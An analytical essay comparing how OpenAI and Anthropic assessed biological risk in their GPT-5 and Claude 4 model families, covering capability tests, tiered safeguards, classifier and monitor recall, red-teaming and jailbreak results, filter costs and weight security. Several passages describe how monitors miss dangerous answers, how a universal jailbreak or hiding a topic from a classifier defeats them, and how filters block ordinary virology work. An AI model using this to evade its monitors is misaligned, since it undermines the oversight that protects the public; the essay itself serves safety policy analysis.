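OpenAI ran five biological evaluations. It also used the results to assess chemical weapons risk, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe and uses the biological tests to represent the whole category. Where relevant, it tested helpful-only versions, and it ran every test at a higher verbosity than developers could select in the API. It also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, because extra computation can raise scores and the model was already near the threshold. OpenAI regards all such results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

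The virology test has 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Experts scored 22.1%, the same as on the similar troubleshooting test that the Claude models had already passed, and every model OpenAI plotted beat that score. OpenAI had previously used an easier version, in which the model picks a single answer, but switched to the multiple-answer format on SecureBio's advice.

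On the open-ended ProtocolQA test, by contrast, every model scored below both the median and the consensus score of human experts. OpenAI converted 108 of LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions about errors in published procedures into short-answer questions, in which the model reads about the failed outcome and has to correct the mistake. On the same questions, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% and a consensus score of 54%.

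Another test, built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in the lab or from colleagues and rarely publish. The questions are multiple choice, and neither company has released them. All the models beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, still scored highest.

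For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down procedures they had personally used, and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each, or 156 in all, and the answers are not available online. Twelve other experts took it, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile, 36.4%. Gpt-5-thinking scored higher than any other model, one percentage point ahead of o3. In its commentary, OpenAI mentions only this ranking, not the threshold.

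The last of the five tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers. OpenAI concluded that the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking "seems to be able" to bring together relevant information on all five stages, but gave no human score for comparison. In April, OpenAI had warned that this test was close to saturation.

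Whether gpt-5-thinking outperformed experts depends on the test and on which experts it is compared with. It scored higher than the median virologist, but lower than the median scientist on ProtocolQA. On tacit knowledge, it scored higher than an unusually good individual expert but lower than the expert consensus. The ProtocolQA result is perhaps the least important, given Epoch AI's objection that an attacker could read the correct version of a published procedure. That objection doesn't apply to TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, and gpt-5-thinking scored only slightly higher there than the older model.

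None of the five tests measures how much a novice gains from using the model, which is what the High threshold describes. OpenAI ran no trial comparable to Anthropic's acquisition trial. It mentions a "novice uplift safeguard test" in which novices gained no significant uplift, but it cites this as evidence that the protections work. The result is weak evidence of how much gpt-5-thinking would have helped novices without those protections.

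### SecureBio's comparison with o3

SecureBio's outside assessment is the best evidence on how much gpt-5-thinking improved on its predecessor, and it found almost no improvement. The Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests are unpublished and use the same method as the Virology Capabilities Test. World-Class Biology contains very hard questions from highly experienced biologists. SecureBio ran each knowledge test ten times, and the table gives the average score and standard deviation across runs.

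| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 ± 1.7% | 42.0 ± 0.9% | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 46.0 ± 1.8% | 44.8 ± 3.3% | Not given |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 ± 3.2% | 58.3 ± 2.1% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 ± 1.3% | 49.2 ± 2.1% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6 ± 2.9% | 44.1 ± 3.3% | Not given |

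The older model, o3, scored higher than gpt-5-thinking on three of the five tests. Most of the gaps are small enough to be noise, except for o3's lead on human pathogens (nearly four standard errors) and gpt-5-thinking's lead on World-Class Biology (about two and a half). xAI's Grok 4 scored in the same range on most of the tests, so this level of knowledge was not unique to OpenAI's models.

SecureBio also gave the models longer tasks, in which they had to design something or control equipment. The ordinary gpt-5-thinking refused all of them, so the scores here are for helpful-only versions. Gpt-5-thinking and o3 scored about the same on a DNA design task (0.975 against 1.000) and a long virology design task (0.825 against 0.830). Gpt-5-thinking did somewhat worse at programming a laboratory robot (0.15 against 0.22). It did better when the DNA task included getting past a safety check (0.579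 against 0.493), which is the result most directly related to misuse.

The helpful-only versions' scores may understate both models' abilities. On the Human Pathogen test, the helpful-only gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost 11 points below the ordinary version, and the helpful-only o3 scored about 12 points below ordinary o3. Refusals were rare or absent on these knowledge tests, so the ordinary models' scores are the better guide there. For the longer tasks, SecureBio had only helpful-only scores. The comparison between the two models is probably still fair, since both were tested as helpful-only versions, but the absolute scores could be too low.

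SecureBio's specialists also questioned the models by hand and found them broadly similar. The US and UK governments' AI institutes also tested gpt-5-thinking's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI reported only what the UK institute found about the safeguards.

### Why was o3 not High?

If gpt-5-thinking and o3 were about equally capable, OpenAI's treatment of o3 tests whether it applied the High threshold consistently. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, in the first launch under the new framework. In the system card, it reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found o3 and its smaller sibling, o4-mini, below the High threshold in every category.

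OpenAI described the biological evidence in almost the same words it used four months later. Several tests showed that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, and it expected them to cross the threshold "in the near future". It had found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the risk limited because experts already know a great deal.

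In April, a helpful-only o3 with web browsing scored 43% on open-ended ProtocolQA, just above the experts' median of 42%. In August, gpt-5-thinking scored below that median by a wider margin. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent explains that OpenAI later lowered o3's score after doing more to remove answers that the model could have found online, but the published score was still 43% when the Safety Advisory Group cleared o3.

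So OpenAI's decision changed even though the capability hardly had. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user. It was the first OpenAI release treated as High, and OpenAI argued then that a series of small gains could add up to crossing the High threshold. This is a good argument, and it avoids the weakness in Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 3.7, but it applies only where there is a gain. SecureBio had found one for ChatGPT agent on questions that required a search through many publications, but it found no consistent gain for gpt-5-thinking over o3.

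The readiness argument explains the difference better. OpenAI was replacing o3 and expected to keep improving gpt-5-thinking, so it made sense to build the protections around the newer model, and there was less to gain from reclassifying o3. On this view, the designation depends on whether OpenAI plans to continue a product line, so two equally capable models can have different designations without contradiction.

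But the same argument gives OpenAI some reason to include the fast model. At launch it planned to combine the fast and thinking models into a single model "in the near future". A combined model that reached High would need the safeguards on all its traffic, including the everyday questions that gpt-5-main was answering in August. OpenAI did not discuss the question, but it could reasonably have wanted to practise on a smaller share of traffic first.

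OpenAI may also have had a more practical reason. By August, it had already built protections for ChatGPT agent, and it reused the same monitoring models for gpt-5-thinking without testing them again. A High designation therefore required much less time than it would have in April, when OpenAI's framework would have required adequate safeguards before o3 could go on sale. Nothing in OpenAI's documents shows that this affected either decision, but it is what we would expect if a developer were more willing to call a borderline model High once the safeguards were ready.

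ChatGPT dropped o3 for signed-in users when GPT-5 arrived, but OpenAI called o3 a "live model" in the GPT-5 system card, which suggests that developers could still reach it through the API. OpenAI did not reclassify o3 in the card. If being on the cusp justified High safeguards in August, o3 should have had them too. If the Safety Advisory Group was right about o3, gpt-5-thinking had more protection than it needed. OpenAI accepted that possibility when it called its decision precautionary. The practical difference was smaller than the labels suggest, because o3 also had a monitor that could block answers on biological and chemical risks.

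### What OpenAI published about the fast model

The comparison with o3 shows that OpenAI was willing to apply High safeguards to a model that might not need them. Concluding that gpt-5-main was safe to exclude from those safeguards requires separate evidence.

OpenAI's system card focuses on gpt-5-thinking and the fast model, gpt-5-main. OpenAI tested gpt-5-main for flattery, factual errors, resistance to jailbreaks and performance on health questions, but the card's text and tables contain no biological capability result for it. SecureBio's table covers only Grok 4 and the ordinary and helpful-only versions of gpt-5-thinking and o3. The text also doesn't explain why gpt-5-main fell below the High threshold. OpenAI said the whole "gpt-5 model series" was below High for cybersecurity, but it published no such statement for biology.

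In its framework, OpenAI had committed to publishing, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary. If the framework applied to gpt-5-main, it is hard to see how the system card met that commitment on biology. If OpenAI thought the fast model had no plausible chance of reaching High, the framework did not apply, and OpenAI could have said so in one sentence. It wrote such a sentence about cybersecurity and AI self-improvement three months later, in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

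Other results in the GPT-5 card give some idea of how the siblings compare, though none is about dangerous biology:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | gpt-5-main | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (difficult medical conversations) | 46.2% | 40.3% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no web access) | 55% | 22% | 46% | 54% |

The medical scores support OpenAI's decision. Gpt-5-main scored about 6 points below o3, which OpenAI had already found to be below High, and more than 20 points below gpt-5-thinking. If ability in virology follows roughly the same pattern, gpt-5-main was some way below the threshold.

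Gpt-5-main answered more than twice as many factual questions correctly as gpt-5-thinking-mini, although the mini model had the heavier safeguards. Reasoning helps with troubleshooting and planning, while stored knowledge helps with recall, and a model's name does not show which matters more for a particular misuse. The smaller of two reasoning models is also not always the weaker one. In a test of attacks on simulated computer networks, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than gpt-5-thinking. A developer can find such reversals only by testing each sibling on the risk in question.

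Biology tests provide a little evidence. GPT-4o, the predecessor of gpt-5-main, scored above the human average of 40% on the older, single-answer version of the virology test, so gpt-5-main probably would have too. But nearly every recent model passed that test, and OpenAI had not treated a pass as a sign of High capability in o3. In May 2026, a later fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, still scored below the expert score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, and gpt-5-main, which was nine months older, presumably did no better.

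These results make it likely that gpt-5-main was less useful to an attacker than gpt-5-thinking, and probably less useful than o3. That is a reasonable basis for leaving it outside the High designation. But outsiders have to infer this from results on medical conversations, general knowledge and other generations of models. OpenAI could have settled most of the question by publishing gpt-5-main's scores on the five tests it was already running.

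Anthropic did much better here. It published Sonnet 4's results even where they were awkward for its decision, as on the long-form virology tasks. Critics can use those results to question the decision, but they can't do the same for OpenAI's because OpenAI gave no figures.

OpenAI had less to prove than Anthropic because its framework lacks Anthropic's rule-out requirement. The gap between OpenAI's two main models was also probably wider than the gap between the Claude models, since both Claude models could reason at length and gpt-5-main did not. Both points make OpenAI's conclusion easier to believe, but they don't explain why OpenAI left it unstated.

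### Which models did the designation cover?

OpenAI's wording adds to the uncertainty. The system card refers to treating "this launch" as High, but its introduction and OpenAI's short summary page name only gpt-5-thinking.

The broader phrase was probably carried over from OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, whose biological section begins with an almost identical sentence. That launch involved only one system, so "this launch" was unambiguous there. OpenAI was more specific when it described the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on GPT-5, which was to treat "the release of gpt-5-thinking" as High. This wording is the most reliable of the three versions because it records the advice OpenAI acted on. It includes gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI explicitly counted as the same model.

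OpenAI applied the same safeguards to gpt-5-thinking-mini, including the biological safety training and account checks, but did not label it High. It probably extended them because the mini model takes over when users reach their usage limits. Otherwise, a user could have escaped the safeguards by asking enough questions.

OpenAI did not name gpt-5-thinking-nano in its descriptions of the biological safety training, the monitors or the account checks. Low capability is a plausible reason for the omission, since nano answered only 11% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but OpenAI did not give that reason. The system card's text and tables also give no biological result for nano.

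Later documents only partly clear this up. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* says that the company classifies "requests to GPT-5" by risk, which could mean requests to the reasoning model or to the whole family. The guide mentions neither nano nor the non-reasoning chat model. The November 2025 addendum covers both the fast and the thinking versions of GPT-5.1, and says that OpenAI was continuing to treat "GPT-5.1" as High, as it had GPT-5, without distinguishing between the two versions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) refers just as loosely to the safeguards used for "other models in the GPT‑5 family".

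OpenAI did not treat gpt-5-main as High in August 2025, although a reader of those two documents could easily conclude that the fast models had been High all along. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that the company treated as High, and "Instant" is the name OpenAI later gave to its fast models, including GPT-5's. By implication, the version of gpt-5-main that developers could use as "gpt-5-chat-latest" was not High either. OpenAI has still not explained whether it tested gpt-5-main or assumed that a fast model did not need the test, and it has not stated nano's status.

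## What did the heavier safeguards add, and what stayed outside them?

Both companies designed their heavier safeguards against attackers without expertise who would need help over weeks or months. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts that help at dozens of questions. Such an attacker would probably need a universal jailbreak that kept working from one question to the next, so both companies concentrated on making such jailbreaks rare rather than on hiding every dangerous fact.

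Suppose a user asks why their virus culture keeps failing. The user could be a student, a vaccine researcher or an attacker. The safeguards that apply to the question depend on which sibling model receives it.

### The question in Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Opus 4 has two classifiers, which Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. One checks each question as it arrives, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off. Anthropic has also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. To build the classifiers, staff first wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the threat. They then had a language model generate examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them.

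Anthropic explained in a footnote to its activation report that the classifiers covered only biological weapons at launch. The CBRN-3 threshold also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, but Opus 4 had none of the new real-time filtering for questions about chemical weapons.

If a dangerous answer gets past the live classifiers, offline monitors may find it later. Anthropic can make these monitors more powerful because they don't have to work in real time. They can't stop the answer, but they help Anthropic estimate how often the live classifiers miss something and how often they block harmless work. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets.

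When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. Training on variations of the first half of the prompts cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

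A vaccine company that needs the blocked answers can apply for an exemption. Anthropic manually checks that the company is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It then switches off certain classifier actions for that company, but continues to monitor its use and can switch them back on.

When Sonnet 4 receives the same question, no Constitutional Classifier checks the input or output, so whether it answers depends on its refusal training. Users don't need exemptions because there is no filter. The rest of the ASL-2 standard still applies, including misuse detection, which can lead Anthropic to act against an account, and filtering of customers' fine-tuning data. Sonnet 4 lacks real-time blocking, ASL-3 offline monitoring and rapid retraining of classifiers.

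Anthropic could technically have protected Sonnet 4 in the same way. Before the launch, it had run a bug bounty that tested the ASL-3 classifiers on Sonnet 3.7, the previous Sonnet model.

### The question in gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main

OpenAI divided biological content into weaponisation, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use. Dual-use knowledge serves both research and weapons. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to refuse all help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A user with a failing virus culture should therefore get a general explanation but no laboratory instructions.

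This approach relies on "safe-completions", a training method that OpenAI used for every GPT-5 model. Older models learned to either answer or refuse each request, which works badly when the user's purpose is unclear. With safe-completions, OpenAI rewards the most helpful answer that is still safe, whatever the user intended.

Two further models check the conversation, including the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast topic classifier decides whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning monitor determines which category the answer falls into and whether the user may see it.

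OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human experts review suspicious accounts, and OpenAI can ban users, look for their other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police.

A developer's product may have thousands of users whom OpenAI cannot tell apart, so OpenAI added an API field called safety_identifier, in which the developer gives each user a separate label. OpenAI can then check answers to a suspicious user before releasing them, or ban that user without cutting off the product's other users. The field was optional at first. OpenAI said it would recommend the field to developers whose traffic contained repeated dangerous requests, and might revoke their access if they declined. It could also ask developers for identity or payment details.

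OpenAI was building a trusted-access programme for legitimate researchers. Approved customers would get detailed dual-use answers, but the system would still block weaponisation. Anthropic already had a vetting process when it launched Claude 4, whereas OpenAI's programme was still a plan.

If ChatGPT's router sends the same question to the fast model, gpt-5-main, most of these steps apparently don't apply, since OpenAI does not list that model as covered by the biological safety training, the two-stage monitor or the account scans. Safe-completions and the general usage policies still apply. OpenAI credited safe-completions with a statistically significant improvement over GPT-4o on requests for illicit help.

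The table compares the layers. "Not listed" means that OpenAI did not name the model when it described the layer.

| Layer | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-5-thinking and -mini | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Refusal training | Refusal training | Safe-completions and specific biological rules | Safe-completions; biological rules not listed |
| Real-time blocking | Classifiers on input and output | None under ASL-2 | Topic classifier, then reasoning monitor | Not listed |
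| Later review | Offline monitoring for the ASL-3 threats | General misuse detection | Automated and expert review for biological threats | Not listed |
| Access for vetted researchers | Exemptions from some blocks | No filter to lift | Planned | No filter listed |

Without the filters, the lower-tier models depend on their own resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic tested both Claude models without ASL-3 protections on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of common jailbreaks. In standard mode, the lower-tier Sonnet 4 did better than Opus 4, with at least one jailbreak working on 6.71% of prompts, compared with 18.21%. With extended thinking, the figure was 2.24% for both. In OpenAI's version of the test, the lower-tier gpt-5-main did worse than gpt-5-thinking on prompts about non-violent crime, giving unsafe answers to 6.6% of them, compared with 0.5%.

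Anthropic put its extra filters on the Claude model that was easier to jailbreak, while OpenAI left its more easily jailbroken model outside its heavier safeguards. Neither jailbreak test focused on biology, and the two companies' figures are not comparable.

### How much did Anthropic's filters stop?

Anthropic sent each model tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests on many subjects and measured how often the response was harmless:

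| Model | Harmless responses |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 without ASL-3 safeguards | 98.43% ± 0.30% |
| Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | 98.76% ± 0.27% |
| Sonnet 4 | 98.99% ± 0.23% |

The filters blocked every harmful biology response, but Opus 4's overall rate of harmless responses rose by only 0.33 percentage points because the filters don't cover subjects such as fraud or hate speech. The rise implies that biology accounted for about a fifth of Opus 4's harmful responses before filtering. Even with the filters, Opus 4 scored slightly below Sonnet 4, though the difference is within the margins of error.

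These results come from single, undisguised requests, which refusal training already handles well. Anthropic built the classifiers to stop people who try hard to get around that training, so the results don't show that the classifiers added little or that Sonnet 4 was better protected against biological misuse.

Tests of the near-final classifiers are more informative. Anthropic reported that the classifiers blocked all the material from one of its own uplift trials, which involved planning an attack. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that combined harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks. This is good evidence of protection against known attacks, but weaker evidence about new ones.

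The classifiers also blocked 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions about failed experiments resemble our user's. Anthropic did not expect to block the whole test, because its designers had left out clearly hazardous information. But the figure suggests that the classifiers also stopped a good deal of ordinary virology. Anthropic described the blocked material as narrow, which is true relative to all its traffic, but it may not seem narrow to a virologist.

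To assess how well the safeguards would resist determined attackers, Anthropic relied partly on a public challenge that used earlier classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four (1.2%) got past them on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. The production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

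Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak was useful. It divided 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. The group using a model without safeguards scored significantly higher than the group using only the internet. The group using a jailbreak on a model with safeguards did no better than the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak had apparently damaged the model's answers. With eight people per group, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be equally unhelpful.

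Anthropic expected that, even with the safeguards, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. Since an attacker would need help for weeks, occasional gaps are less dangerous than a permanent one. The frequency is a forecast, however, and the gaps would be more dangerous if a short period of access were enough.

### How much did OpenAI's filters stop?

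OpenAI tested its models' safety training separately from the filters meant to catch any remaining unsafe responses. On difficult prompts written by experts with biosafety-related doctorates, gpt-5-thinking responded safely 92.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 82.9% for o3.

A filter's recall is the share of its targets that it catches. Its precision is the share of the cases it flags that really are targets. OpenAI had measured both for ChatGPT agent, whose monitoring models it reused for GPT-5:

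| Filter | What it looks for | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor, hard cases | Dangerous help with biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

The safeguards block a dangerous answer only if the topic classifier detects the subject and the monitor detects the danger. Multiplying their recalls (0.960 × 0.838) gives about 0.80, which would mean that about one dangerous answer in five gets through.

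This figure is only illustrative. Multiplying the recalls assumes that the two filters make their mistakes independently, but this assumption has little effect on the result. If both recalls applied to the same set of cases, the combined figure would range from 0.798, if the filters never missed the same case, to 0.838, if the monitor also missed everything the topic classifier missed.

The bigger problem is that OpenAI measured the two recalls on different material. It tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels, and counted whether the classifier recognised biology of any kind. It tested the monitor on hard examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, with labels from biology experts. The combined recall could be well above 0.80 for undisguised dangerous requests, and well below it for an attacker who hides the subject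 from the topic classifier. The system also checks several points in each exchange, so it may catch an attempt it missed earlier.

If each attempt were independent, even a recall of 0.80 would stop most people who need many answers, because the chance of getting ten dangerous answers in a row would be about one in ten million. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, since a method that works once is likely to work again. Average recall is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

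Red-teaming gives some idea of the whole system's strength. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 possible jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Three contained information specific enough to be practically useful, and OpenAI found that the monitor would have blocked them. On a platform run by the security company Gray Swan, 0.98% of 28,367 attempts produced a successful jailbreak report against the model. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and judged that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

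The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that defeated every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the system card was published. In a later account of the collaboration, OpenAI said it had given the testers unreleased prototypes, its internal policy on biological misuse and the monitors' reasoning, all of which an ordinary attacker would lack. OpenAI argued that developing the jailbreak in practice would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

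These results cover gpt-5-thinking and its filters. OpenAI published no equivalent biological red-teaming of gpt-5-main, so the size of the difference between the tiers is unknown.

### What did the filters cost?

A filter that runs on every conversation uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless work. According to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the method's original prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing. Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

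Those figures come from research done some months before Opus 4. Anthropic gave no number for the launch, but said that testing suggested only a "moderate" computing overhead and that it had reduced false positives significantly since the research phase. The system card reports that Opus 4 wrongly refused 0.07% of harmless requests and Sonnet 4 0.23%. Anthropic did not list a separate result with the ASL-3 filters on, so these figures probably include only refusals by the models themselves.

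An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. A filter that most users almost never notice can still block a biologist every day. In the retraining test, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This was a test of one response to jailbreaks, so the production rate may have been different.

OpenAI chose to accept more false alarms in return for higher recall. The topic classifier had a precision of 0.737, so about a quarter of the conversations it flagged were not about biology, but these mistakes only lead to a second check. A false alarm from the reasoning monitor can block a useful answer. About 35% of the hard cases it flagged were acceptable, though the rate should be much lower in ordinary use because OpenAI deliberately included borderline questions in the test. OpenAI did not publish its computing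 costs.

In 2025, cost was a reasonable argument for keeping such filters on one tier. A separate classifier uses roughly the same computing per word whichever model it is used with, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model. A filter that was affordable on Opus 4 could have added heavily to the cost of running Sonnet 4.

Newer filters have made this argument much weaker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a linear probe, which scores how harmful the conversation looks by taking a learned weighted sum of signals the guarded model already produces as it writes. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the whole exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

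The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses what the guarded model has already computed. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Its computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. If the previous overhead was the original 23.7%, the new one would be about 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates for Opus 4 traffic.

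Red-teamers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in the new design, compared with 0.019 in the older one, so the saving did not come from weaker protection. However, the new rate is based on a single vulnerability.

Other developers have reached similar conclusions about cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) estimates that using a comparably capable model to check every conversation could double running costs, and recommends probes as much cheaper. It also warns that probes can fail when conversations differ from those in their training data. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI added filters based on internal signals to some GPT-5.6 models.

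When filters add around 1% to the computing a model needs, a developer can no longer easily use that overhead to justify leaving a sibling unfiltered. The developer still has to train a probe for each model, investigate suspicious accounts and vet researchers, and this work grows with the number of users covered. The remaining argument for a lower tier is that the model is not dangerous enough to need the filters, so the decision depends more on the capability tests.

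Even in 2025, OpenAI could have run the fast topic classifier on all gpt-5-main traffic and the reasoning monitor only on conversations about biology, which would have taken less computation than full coverage. This would have slowed some answers from a model whose main attraction was speed. OpenAI did not say whether it had considered this option.

### Can siblings have different protection against theft?

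Anthropic formally needed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, which guards against theft of model weights, only for Opus 4, but most of what it built protects the whole company.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. Staff devices run only approved software, and important code changes need additional review. Employees get only temporary access to model weights, and they must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, so it has time to notice a theft. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles.

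Anthropic describes nearly all of these measures without distinguishing between models. Employees do not have separate laptops for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and the approval rule covers "model weights" in general. If both models are on the same systems, Sonnet 4 gets most of the ASL-3 protection automatically, and giving it less would take extra work. Anthropic has not published where it keeps Sonnet 4's weights, so this shared protection is likely but unconfirmed.

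Anthropic could still let more employees apply for access to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4, or store copies of Sonnet 4 in more places. It could also use outside cloud providers with weaker controls for Sonnet 4, since it requires partners to match ASL-3 security only for models under that standard. I know of no public evidence that it did any of these things.

The limit on outgoing data may protect the sibling models unequally. At a fixed speed, a file half the size takes half as long to steal. If Sonnet 4 is smaller than Opus 4, as seems likely, Anthropic would have less time to catch someone stealing Sonnet 4's weights.

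Anthropic had to build the company-wide security controls before releasing even one ASL-3 model, and extending them to Sonnet 4 probably cost little. Releasing Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3 therefore saved Anthropic much less on security than on filtering.

OpenAI did not publicly distinguish between sibling models in its security for model weights either. One paragraph of the system card describes protecting the weights of "the GPT-5 models" through access controls, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. It mentions special measures for "high-risk model weights" but does not specify which models these cover. OpenAI had used almost the same paragraph for ChatGPT agent a month earlier. At that time, the online post *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* criticized OpenAI for not saying whether it met its own High standard for security, and called the standard too vague for outsiders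 to check.

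## Did splitting the family protect launch dates and product range?

In both families, the upper-tier and lower-tier siblings went on sale on the same day. Splitting the family may have protected the launch date, or the heavier safeguards may have been ready in time anyway. To tell which, we need to know who got which model and what the companies would have had to do without a split.

### Who got which model at launch

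Anthropic's launch post, *Claude 4*, introduced Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together on 22 May 2025. The paid plans (Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise) included both models. Free users got only Sonnet 4, as MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025) confirmed the same day.

Developers could use both models through Anthropic's API and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. AWS's *Introducing Claude 4 in Amazon Bedrock* described both as generally available from that day. Launching on the cloud services took more preparation than launching on Anthropic's own systems, because the ASL-3 rules also apply to models on a partner's computers. Anthropic reported that its classifiers worked consistently in all environments, although offline monitoring differed in some technical details.

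Anthropic did not raise prices to pay for the filters. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 cost the same as the earlier Opus and Sonnet models. Opus 4 cost five times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as Sonnet 4, which alone could explain why free users did not get Opus 4.

OpenAI's rollout, which began on 7 August, was slower, but most of the delays did not match the split between safeguard levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5 and the new era of work* (2025) announced access to GPT-5 for Team customers and API developers that day, and for Enterprise and Edu customers a week later. The later group therefore waited for the whole system, including the fast model that had no High safeguards.

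Free users could start using GPT-5 on the first day, but OpenAI warned that it might take a few days to reach all of them, according to BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts*. *GPT-5 rollout updates*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the rollout was taking longer because it was "a massive change at big scale".

| Model | Who could use it at launch | API price per million tokens (input / output) |
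|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Paid Claude plans; developers | $15 / $75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Free and paid Claude plans; developers | $3 / $15 |
| gpt-5-thinking | ChatGPT, with tight limits for free users; developers | $1.25 / $10 |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | ChatGPT's $200-a-month plan | Not in the API |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | ChatGPT, after usage limits; developers | $0.25 / $2 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | Developers | $0.05 / $0.40 |
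| gpt-5-main | ChatGPT; developers | $1.25 / $10 |
| gpt-5-main-mini | ChatGPT, after usage limits | Not in the API |

Neowin's *OpenAI officially launches GPT-5 for all ChatGPT users* is the source for the prices of the three GPT-5 reasoning models. It also reports that GPT-5 was available at launch in Microsoft Azure, GitHub Models and the paid plans of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, among other places. Willison noted that only ChatGPT's $200 subscribers could use the pro setting.

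Free users did get less access to the upper tier than to the lower one. According to ITC.ua's *OpenAI reveals limits on GPT-5 in ChatGPT for the free version*, they could send ten messages every five hours, but only one a day to the thinking model. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could choose the thinking model for 200 messages a week. Beebom's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, Makes It Free for All ChatGPT Users* adds that full reasoning would reach free users gradually. These limits are more likely due to the cost of long reasoning than to biological risk, since paying users had the same model under the same safeguards from the first day.

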